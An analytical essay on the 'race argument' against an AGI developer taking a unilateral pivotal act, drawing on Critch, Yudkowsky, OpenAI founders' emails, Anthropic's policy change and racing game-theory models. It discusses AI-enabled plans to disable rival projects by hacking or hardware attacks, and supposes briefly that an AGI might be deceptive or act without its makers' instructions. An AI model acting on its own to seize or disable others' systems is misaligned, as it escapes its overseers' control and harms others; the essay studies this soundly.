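# Acting alone or together on AGI: the race argument against a developer who would save the world by itself

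## What would it mean for one developer to save the world alone?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Building either is a political problem as well as a technical one, because other people are trying to build it too. Some AI safety researchers favour a drastic solution, in which the first developer with an AGI it can trust uses it to stop every other project before one of them builds a dangerous AGI, without waiting for anyone's agreement. The race argument against this is that a developer with such a plan, or merely suspected of having one, may scare rivals into hurrying, neglecting safety or attacking, and so cause the disaster it hoped to prevent.

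The developer may be a company or a state project. Its AGI has to be aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what its makers intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines success by two goals: avoiding a loss of control, and getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI. A developer trying to save the world alone needs something like both. An AI too weak to hurt anyone is easy to control, but it can't stop other projects. The developer therefore needs a powerful AI, and if it can't control that AI, it has created the danger it was worried about.

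To save the world alone, a developer with an obedient AGI must also be able to make the other projects stop. That requires a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, which may take less than superintelligence. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) take up Kaj Sotala's suggestion that an AI which never improves itself could still win such a lead if it is good enough at designing weapons or at military and political planning. They think a superpower would be closest to such a lead, since it already has nuclear weapons, secret intelligence and a lot of money. Even a narrow AI that calculates nuclear war scenarios might be enough, if it let a nuclear power strike with little chance of retaliation. This is conjecture, but it suggests that rivals could have reason to worry well before anyone has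 a superintelligence.

A pivotal act is a single large action, taken with the help of AGI, that ends the danger from other AGI projects. The usual example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the idea's best-known defender, explained in reply to the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch that he chose this example to be frank about how scary such acts are. The effect of a pivotal act has to last, and literally burning all GPUs would not achieve that, because chip factories would make new ones and governments would now treat the developer as an enemy. Closing the factories as well (Turchin and colleagues put their number at around 200 in 2019) might still not be enough, because the world may already have enough computers to build an AGI. A milder candidate from the same discussion is to have the AGI build fast-running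 emulations of human brains, then run thousands of copies of the best thinkers, who would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally where one looked dangerous.

### The three-step case for a pivotal act

Critch thinks that developers should not plan such acts. In 2022 he nevertheless set out the reasoning in favour, which he had heard from dozens of people. At least a dozen of those he had met, he wrote, were not joking. It goes roughly like this:

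1. AGI is a dangerous technology that could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but lets the other projects carry on, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI in the end, and it will kill everyone.
3. Therefore the first group, once it believes that it can safely give its AGI instructions, should use it to build the means of destroying the other groups' hardware.

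The developer might stop its competitors with nanotechnology that attacks GPUs, or with drones carrying small electromagnetic charges. Critch also lists hacking into competitors' systems, using AI-generated media campaigns to get those competitors shut down by law, and simply threatening them.

This reconstruction looks fair, even though it comes from an opponent. A defender of pivotal acts who replied to Critch thought most of humanity's hope lay in someone performing one. The same writer expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless a pivotal act or a more gradual process with the same result came first.

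The dispute over pivotal acts is mostly among people who accept that AGI could kill everyone. Critch accepts this, and he also accepts that some later project would probably build an unsafe AGI if nothing prevented it, though he prefers to write that "the world allows" those projects to continue, rather than that the first group to build AGI does. But he rejects the inference that the first group must stop the others itself, because it could show outsiders what its systems can do and get their help. Yudkowsky answers that nothing weaker than a pivotal act will suffice.

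The conclusion depends on three assumptions beyond the two premises. Nobody else can stop the remaining projects in time, the first group is right about the safety of its own AGI, and pursuing the plan does not make things worse before it is carried out. The race argument is an objection to the third assumption.

Daniel Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, gives an arithmetical reason to stop the other projects rather than hope that they will be careful too. (A fast takeoff is an AI's very quick climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) If each project carries some risk of an existential catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially until something ends the period of risk. If the projects are independent and each carries a risk p, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n. With an illustrative p of 5 per cent,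 the chance of survival is 60 per cent after ten projects, 36 per cent after twenty and 8 per cent after fifty.

This is a good reason to want the period of risk to end. It is a weaker reason to want one developer to end it by force, because the decay depends on p staying constant. If the first project carried the same 5 per cent risk but each later project were half as risky as the one before, the chance of survival would never drop below 90 per cent, however many projects followed. Regulation or safety methods cheap enough for everyone to use might reduce the risk in this way. An advocate of the pivotal act has to believe that neither will do so in time.

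That pessimism has some support. Dewey warns that many projects may be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust way to control their AI. Turchin and colleagues recall that the Manhattan Project scientists, who built the first atomic bomb, studied beforehand whether it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later nuclear programmes were less careful. The Soviets exploded a bomb over their own troops, and Indian workers dropped explosives meant for their country's first bomb while assembling it. If AGI development followed the same pattern, the leader would be the most careful builder and the followers would be more dangerous. But two anecdotes about bombs can't establish that, and a leader in a hurry might be no more careful than anyone else.

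### From one company to a world body

One developer or state can carry out a unilateral strategy without the consent of others, while a multilateral strategy works only if several developers or states agree to it and keep to it. Other strategies fall between these extremes, and researchers have divided the range in different ways.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people but can survive a few defectors. A local strategy needs only one capable group with enough money. He thought local strategies were generally the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than bringing about a worldwide political change. He acknowledged that majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed if people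 have decades to build a movement and some luck.

Whether a majority is enough for AI depends, on this account, on whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe, which nobody gets to choose. If one can, catastrophe will come eventually even if most builders are careful, because sooner or later one won't be. AIs whose makers deliberately limit them don't help either, unless they are strong enough to defeat the unlimited ones or prevent them from being built. Yudkowsky also thought that sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely, so the first AI past some threshold might settle the outcome for everybody. He concluded that the first such AI had to be friendly. If no sharp jumps came, he thought it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs friendly.

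That chapter is about getting the first AI right, more than about a company that orders its AI to disable the competition. Dewey keeps the two apart. He finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- international coordination;
- a sovereign AI, that is, a superintelligence that acts independently on a global scale;
- an AI-empowered project, whose members use AI to end the danger;
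- some other decisive technological advantage, which need not come from AI.

The pivotal act in the three-step case counts as an AI-empowered project, since people give the instructions. Dewey also distinguishes a proactive AI, which prevents other AIs from arising and may start preemptive wars to do so, from a reactive AI, which only limits the harm when another AI takes off. A developer with a reactive AI would need to do far less to its rivals, at least at first.

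Turchin and colleagues use "local" differently from Yudkowsky. For them, a local solution makes one particular AI safe, by aligning it or by confining it in a "box", and a global solution makes sure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. A pivotal act is therefore local in Yudkowsky's sense, because one group can do it, and global in theirs, because it covers every AI. They divide global solutions into four groups. In the first, "No AI", a ban or some other obstacle keeps anyone from building AGI. In the second, "One AI", the first superintelligent AI prevents any others. In the third, a net of many AIs polices itself and restrains any rogue among them. In the fourth, people become part of the AI, for example by augmenting their own minds. They write that a local solution can become global mainly through an outside mechanism, such as an international agreement, or because the first AI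 built on it becomes the only power in the world.

A company that acts on its own judgement is at the unilateral end of the range from unilateral to multilateral action. According to Turchin and colleagues, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has supported Yudkowsky's work, planned in the 2000s to create the first friendly AI itself, and later turned to safety research for others to use. To its neighbours, a state that acts without their consent is hardly less unilateral than a company, but it has powers that no company has, including an army and the legal authority to make its own companies comply.

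An alliance falls somewhere between acting alone and acting with everyone's agreement, since its members have agreed to the plan but outsiders have not. Turchin and colleagues imagine the most developed countries banning self-improving AI by law, with military coalitions then enforcing the ban in smaller, rogue countries, much as a coalition formed for the Iraq war of 2003. Yudkowsky had classed halting a technology as a strategy that tends to require unanimity and is therefore close to impossible. A coalition avoids the need for unanimity by using force against the minority of countries that don't consent, and to them it would look much like a pivotal act.

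The most multilateral option is a world body, such as a United Nations agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Turchin and colleagues thought such an agency would need the right to use force, perhaps including cyber or even nuclear weapons, and would in effect be a world government for containing AI. They saw little support for one unless a spectacular AI accident happened first.

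So force remains as one moves along the range. Critch prefers a gradual process across many institutions and states to any single act. One outcome he describes is an "AI immune system", which would combine a far more secure internet with a network of devices that would disable any hardware apparently running rogue AI. Yudkowsky reasonably asked in reply who would run those devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. Plans along the range differ in who has agreed to the use of force and who controls it, and that directly affects how much others will fear them.

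### Three kinds of rival

People in AI laboratories tend to think first of other companies as rivals. A rival company can hire faster, release sooner, cut its safety tests short or go to court. It can also adopt the same plan and try to carry it out first, but it can't lawfully attack the developer.

The developer's own government has the most direct means of ending the plan or taking it over, though it may not look like a rival because it might share the developer's hopes. Dewey argues that an effective strategy has to withstand nationalisation, regulation and restriction by governments. Turchin and colleagues mention a superpower that gets its AGI by seizing the archives and work of a large private company. A company's unilateral plan could in this way suddenly become a state's, run by people the company never chose.

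A foreign power can neither regulate nor nationalise the developer, so it is left with rougher tools: spying, a crash programme of its own, sabotage or war. Analysts worry most about the United States and China. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from a University of Pennsylvania institute and the research organisation RAND, starts from the expectation that the two countries' race towards AGI will intensify along with their wider strategic competition. Turchin and colleagues point out that if the first AGI is American, a pivotal act would require it to prevent a Chinese one, which could be an act of war under international law. A Chinese government that saw this coming would have little reason to care whether the AGI belonged to the US government or to a company in California.

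According to the race argument, a developer that plans to save the world alone adds to the danger before its AGI has stopped a single project. This holds even if AGI is as dangerous as the developer believes, the other projects would end in catastrophe, and the developer would use its power only to prevent this. Its rivals can't know its intentions, and a plan to disable them by force threatens them whether or not the planner means well. They can respond by speeding up, dropping safety work to save time. The developer then does the same to keep its lead, and p rises for every project in the race, including the one that was supposed to be safe. If the rivals are strong enough, they can instead attack before the AGI is ready. Some strategists liken this threat to mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

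## Why would rivals react before the developer has done anything?

Critch objects that advocates of pivotal acts judge the act and ignore the years leading up to it. A company that plans to shut down every other AGI project must first raise money, hire people who will go along with the plan, and spend years working alongside the companies it intends to disable. Some of its staff will leave for those companies and talk about the plan. Other developers will then know that somebody plans to destroy their hardware, and they will react even though the AGI that would do it doesn't exist yet and may never.

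Critch expects rivals to race. If one developer intends to stop all the others, AGI becomes a contest with a single winner, and everyone else loses any control over the future, along with the chance to try their own ideas for making AI safe. That chance could matter most to the people who care most about safety, because a researcher who thinks a rival's alignment method will fail has a strong reason to finish first.

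Critch also expects staff at other companies to become afraid. They would learn that the developer is willing to violate their property, and they might fear for their lives, since an attack on a data centre can go wrong and hurt people nearby. He thinks frightened developers would take more risks and do less safety work. That last step is less certain, because a small company with no hope of winning might respond by guarding its buildings better or asking its government for protection, and neither makes its AI more dangerous. Fear would probably lead developers to rush mainly when they think they could finish first.

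The plan would also damage the project that adopts it. Its staff would have to put up with a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, which would make it hard for them to work in good faith with neighbouring institutions. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well and begin to distrust one another, because a new employee who questioned the plan might look like someone about to betray it. If the team did obtain a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the project down or defend themselves. Hurrying then would be dangerous, because the team would also need to check whether its AGI was really aligned. These predictions come from an opponent of the plan, but they are plausible for any secretive project with a strong sense of mission.

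Several people who replied to Critch doubted that intentions matter this much. One thought the incentives to race were already so strong that a developer's plan would add little to them. Another argued that well-meaning developers have no reason to race each other, since each should be just as happy for another to perform the pivotal act, and that they would have to race ill-meaning developers anyway. A critic who accepted that rivals would react still thought that aiming to act alone was much more likely to succeed.

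The argument about well-meaning developers fails if they disagree about who is well-meaning, and they usually do. The point about existing incentives is harder to answer. Anyone who makes the race argument has to show that the plan, or the suspicion of one, makes the race worse than money and national rivalry alone would.

### Who should hold the off switch?

Critch thinks humanity should develop the means to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for instance when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. His example is a non-nuclear device that destroys electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and that people could deploy quickly over a wide area. He prefers this to explosives or brainwashing campaigns, which do more damage to everything else. But he opposes an AGI developer planning to build and use such devices itself.

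He also has a practical objection, apart from racing and fear. The developer would have its AGI carry out the attack, or at least prescribe it, and the AGI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers don't understand. Invading other people's property is already dangerous, and this risk makes it more so. It also matters that the developer is a competitor. Most people accept that a fire brigade may break down their door, but they would feel differently if a rival shop across the road made the same preparations.

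The distinction works well among companies in one country, where a government can hold the devices and be accountable for their use. It works less well between countries, because a foreign rival would fear the devices no matter who held them, and somebody would have to decide which countries count as irresponsible. Yudkowsky thought the proposal was obviously impossible in real life. He told Critch to first get a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous), because that should be vastly simpler.

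Another reader suggested a compromise, in which the developer tries to persuade governments to do the job and shuts down the other projects itself only if they don't. This would do little to reassure rivals, because the developer would still be preparing to attack them and would decide for itself when persuasion had failed.

### Would anyone find out?

Rivals can react to a plan only if they learn of it or guess it. Their chance of learning of it depends a good deal on how many people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the secret in any year, independently of the others. The probability that n people keep the secret for t years is then 0.999^(nt).

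OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had 55 staff in July 2017 and hoped to have 900 by the end of 2020, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with its co-founder Elon Musk. If all 55 had known of such a plan, it would have had a 76 per cent chance of staying secret for five years. The chance would be 1 per cent with 900 people and 98 per cent with five. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a leadership group of five to Musk in 2015, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*.

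A small circle could therefore keep the secret, as long as everyone else believed they were working for an ordinary AI company. Critch has in mind a project that hires people to carry out the plan, but a more cunning developer might hire people to build AGI and tell them the rest of the plan once the AGI was ready.

Secrets in this industry do come out, though often slowly. In December 2018 Altman emailed Musk to say that he would rather not put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in an email. OpenAI published the message six years later, which may be too late to matter in a race.

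Staff who change jobs could spread news faster than lawsuits do. When Musk launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he hired from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Tesla, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk jerk but talent magnet for OpenAI early on* (2023). xAI later sued OpenAI over trade secrets, and a judge dismissed the case because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is better evidence of how much companies worry about departing staff than of what those staff reveal. We also can't tell from such anecdotes how often plans leak, because the secrets that staff keep don't lead to court cases.

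Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. A developer that kept such a promise would have trouble hiding a plan that its own researchers thought reckless.

Secrecy also harms developers who have nothing to hide. If a company with a secret plan looks just like a company without one, rivals have to suspect both, and a denial hardly helps. If a rival puts the chance that a developer has such a plan at 20 per cent, and expects every innocent developer and nine in ten guilty ones to deny it, a denial should lower its estimate only to about 18 per cent. To reassure rivals further, the developer would have to do something a guilty one would refuse to do, such as letting outsiders inspect its work or giving up sole control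 of its AI.

OpenAI's founders had a version of this argument among themselves. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a new for-profit company, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it. He added that this would change quickly, and that on a board of sixteen he would have about 25 per cent of the influence. A week later, two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they feared he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". They also took his insistence on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, as a sign of how much control mattered to him.

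Sutskever and Brockman objected to a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, though they didn't accuse him of planning to. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough, and the talks ended. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so they may show him in a poor light. But Sutskever and Brockman told him in the same letter how much they wanted to work with him, and they still wouldn't rely on his word. A competitor or a foreign government has much less reason to rely on a developer's word.

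A developer may frighten people because it could act, even if it has no plan to do so and everyone believes its denials. Its leaders may change their minds or lose their jobs, or a government may take over the company. One person who replied to Critch added that the AGI might act without instructions. An aligned AGI that foresaw another project ending the world might prevent it regardless of what its makers intended, and other laboratories would have to account for that possibility.

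Internal checks might help reassure rivals. For companies whose AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop even the chief executive from bypassing the company's own usage rules. Rivals would still need a way to verify these controls.

This makes Critch's conclusion broader, because rivals may fear any developer that gets close to AGI first, even one that has never considered a pivotal act. It also weakens the conclusion, because the leading developer gains little by giving up on pivotal acts if nobody can tell that it has done so. A publicly announced plan would surely make things worse, but a secret one might add little to the suspicion the leader already faces.

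### What the founders of the AI companies feared

Critch wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts, so their history can't show how rivals respond to a developer that openly plans one. But it contains a good example of how people respond to a developer they merely suspect of wanting too much power.

The suspected developer was Google, together with DeepMind, its London AI laboratory, and OpenAI's founders planned from the beginning to build general AI first. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the same email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI". In another early email,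 part of a collection of court documents published by Tech Emails, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it "for individual empowerment".

By February 2016 Musk was telling Altman and Brockman that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", which he and others attributed to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. When Sutskever and Brockman wrote to refuse Musk control, they agreed with him that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship.

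In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who had acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, went further and told Musk that there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and that it would be irresponsible not to look for a way to do so. Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis in a meaningful way. This was only a private exchange, but it is close to what Critch describes, since people who feared what a rival might do with AGI discussed hindering him years before he could have had it.

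China had a similar effect on them. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed the same day and sketched a path from a non-profit to a for-profit company that also made hardware, and then to a government project at an unspecified date. Judging by these emails, the Chinese government had published a strategy but had not done anything to OpenAI.

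OpenAI's founders gave distrust of another developer's stewardship as a reason for starting a new one. They did not conclude that they should race whatever the risk. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote in January 2018, and he wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. But he still wanted to go faster, and in the same email he asked for custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and hundreds more staff. He also believed that only OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

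OpenAI then became the company that others distrusted. Fortune reported that Musk had expressed disgust with the company's direction in the year he launched xAI, which he called "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. xAI's official goal, to "understand the true nature of the universe", had nothing to do with restraining OpenAI.

Two other companies that came out of OpenAI fit the pattern less clearly. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a company for building reliable and steerable AI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. Distrust of OpenAI may have partly motivated both launches, but neither company said so in its announcement. The evidence that distrust of a rival was a motive is strong for OpenAI,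 fair for xAI and mostly inference for Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

### Money, talent and ambition

The same emails also contain more ordinary motives. In his first message, Altman suggested that the technology should belong to the world through a non-profit, but that the people working on it should get "startup-like compensation". Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that when Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, Musk objected that this would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook were spending, and wanted to announce $1 billion. According to OpenAI, the founders had concluded by early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. That gave them a reason to become a business regardless of what they thought of Hassabis.

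Money, as well as fear, influenced Sutskever and Brockman personally. In their letter of September 2017, they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. This was why they had not pressed the question of who would control the AGI, and they now thought they had been wrong. By their own account, the hope of making money had made them less worried about a dictatorship for a while.

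The labs also competed for researchers. Musk wrote in 2016 that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He later testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page stopped being friends with him when Sutskever left Google for OpenAI. Such quarrels happen in any industry where a few people have rare skills, and can be explained without any theory about AGI. The researchers also liked the science. Sutskever's 2017 updates to Musk dwell on a computer-game bot and a robot hand learning to solve a Rubik's cube, and he called it "magical" that AI systems could learn by playing against each other.

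Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, seems to be a more conventional rival who wanted his company to have a good technology. In testimony quoted by PC Gamer, he said Microsoft followed DeepMind because neural networks seemed likely to bring breakthroughs in fields like language translation, and Microsoft wanted to take part in them. If most executives are like Nadella, they will compete hard without fearing a rival's plan, so dropping the plan won't make them compete less.

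These motives are difficult to separate, partly because the founders were often asking each other for money or commitment when they wrote. Raising the fear of an AGI dictatorship can help persuade a billionaire to fund a laboratory. The lawsuit doesn't resolve the question either. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted its finding, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose.

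Google and DeepMind were already working on AI before OpenAI existed, and Microsoft had its own reasons to follow them, so there would probably have been a race even if nobody had feared a dictatorship. But that fear helped bring in a competitor that soon wanted billions of dollars and thousands of chips. This supports a modest form of the race argument, in which suspicion of a rival's intentions adds developers and speed to a race that has other causes. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because a founder who starts a company out of distrust may be more careful than the people already in the race, or may only believe they are.

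### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy is more direct evidence of how competition affects caution. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did, but Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026.

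Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

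Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to change its policy in advance. The company worries about catastrophe, yet it loosened a safety commitment because its competitors might be careless. Nobody had threatened to destroy its data centres, and it gave no sign of fearing a pivotal act.

Competition was only part of the explanation, though. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several other reasons:

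- The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the protections it might need later could be impossible for one company. It cited a RAND report, according to which security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

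A company with no rivals would still have faced the ambiguous tests and the hackers, but it could have waited for better tests without anyone overtaking it.

Anthropic also described the opposite effect. In 2023 it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would copy each other's safety measures, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and adopting a written framework demands less of a company than pausing. Still, rivals can become more careful in response to a developer's announcement. Critch would presumably say that Anthropic gave its rivals a reason to cooperate, and that they would have reason to hurry if a developer planned to shut them down.

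In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good protections and its own are worse. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

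These commitments don't include a promise to delay in a close race where some competitors are careless, although rushed safety work seems most likely in a close race. Anthropic's reason for carrying on is that a pause would give less careful developers the lead. That reason depends on Anthropic being right that it is more careful. In David Tan's model, this belief creates a "saviour premium", an extra incentive to go first.

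## How does confidence in one's own safety make racing rational?

Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a developer would rationally join a race that everyone expects to be dangerous. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to deploy an AGI, so none of their models is based on observed behaviour. The researchers calculate what rational players would do under certain assumptions, and their conclusions are opposite because their assumptions differ.

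### Enmity, rivals and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does.

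Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If every team chooses that level, or s = 1 if that figure is above 1, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its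 own choice. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), so it rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the risk of disaster comes out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
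| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A plan to act alone would affect this race through enmity. If a rival expects the winner to shut down its laboratory or dominate its country, it has more to lose from the winner's success, and its e goes up. With two teams that know nobody's capability, raising e from 0.5 to 1 takes the risk from zero to 50 per cent, although the technology hasn't changed. This supports Critch's claim that a plan for a pivotal act would make others less careful. But if money and national rivalry have already pushed e close to 1, the plan can't add much, as some of his readers objected. (The model leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's triumph.)

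In this model, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its closest rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a big lead lets it be careful. This is a problem for a developer that wants to reassure its rivals by opening its laboratory, because inspectors looking for a secret plan would also learn how close it was to AGI.

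More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

Teams with no enmity and no knowledge of capabilities choose complete safety, which fits the objection that well-meaning developers have no reason to race each other. But these teams have no reason to think a rival would be less careful than they are. A team that did think so might want to win even if it felt no ill will toward its rival.

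### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, examines the decision to deploy. The two players are states, though the reasoning would work for companies too. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities matter:

- V, the value of a safe AGI;
- I, the leader's investment;
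- D, the cost of a catastrophe to each player;
- π, the probability that the AGI is safe;
- S, the follower's share of the value.

The leader expects a payoff of (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. Both include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, because a misaligned AGI harms the follower as much as the leader.

A player prefers leading to following when the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. D cancels when the two are compared, so leading is better when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. A player with no rival to worry about would deploy only if the leader's payoff was above zero. This requires V to be above the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D, unlike the preemption threshold.

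In an invented example, the investment is 10, a catastrophe costs each player 200, the follower gets nothing, and the AGI is safe with probability 0.8. The preemption threshold is then 10/0.8 = 12.5, and the survival threshold is (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5. If the AGI is worth 40, the leader can expect to lose 18 and the follower 40, so each player would rather lead, even though leading is worse than having no AGI. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

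The width of this region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, which is 50 in the example. If D doubles to 400, the survival threshold rises to 112.5 while the preemption threshold stays at 12.5, so the region widens to 100. Tan's Proposition 3 has the wrong sign because it subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, but the conclusion that the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse is correct.

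Even a developer that waited for the survival threshold would deploy too early from society's point of view, because it would ignore its rival's losses. If D is 200 and both players' losses count, deployment makes sense only when V exceeds 112.5.

This contradicts the common expectation that people will stop if the danger is bad enough. The algebra is sound, but it compares leading with following, and a player can follow only if another leads. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy.

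### The saviour premium

So far both players have been equally safe. Now suppose that a developer puts its own probability of building a safe AGI at π_self and its rival's at a lower figure, π_rival. If the follower gets no share, the advantage of leading over following is:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, the expected harm that the developer believes it prevents by deploying before a less careful rival. The preemption threshold becomes (I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

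In the example, a developer that rates its own safety at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.78 has a premium of 4, and its threshold falls from 12.5 to 7.5. If it rates the rival at 0.75, the threshold is zero. If it rates the rival at 0.70, the threshold is −12.5, so the developer deploys even if it gets no prize. It then expects to lose 50, compared with 60 if the rival went first.

A worse catastrophe now makes the developer hurry more. When D is 200, a developer must think itself five percentage points safer than its rival before it will deploy without any reward, but when D is 2,000, half a percentage point is enough. The developers who worry most about extinction are therefore the easiest to persuade that they must go first, as long as they think they are even slightly safer. Tan connects this with the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors decides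 for all of them.

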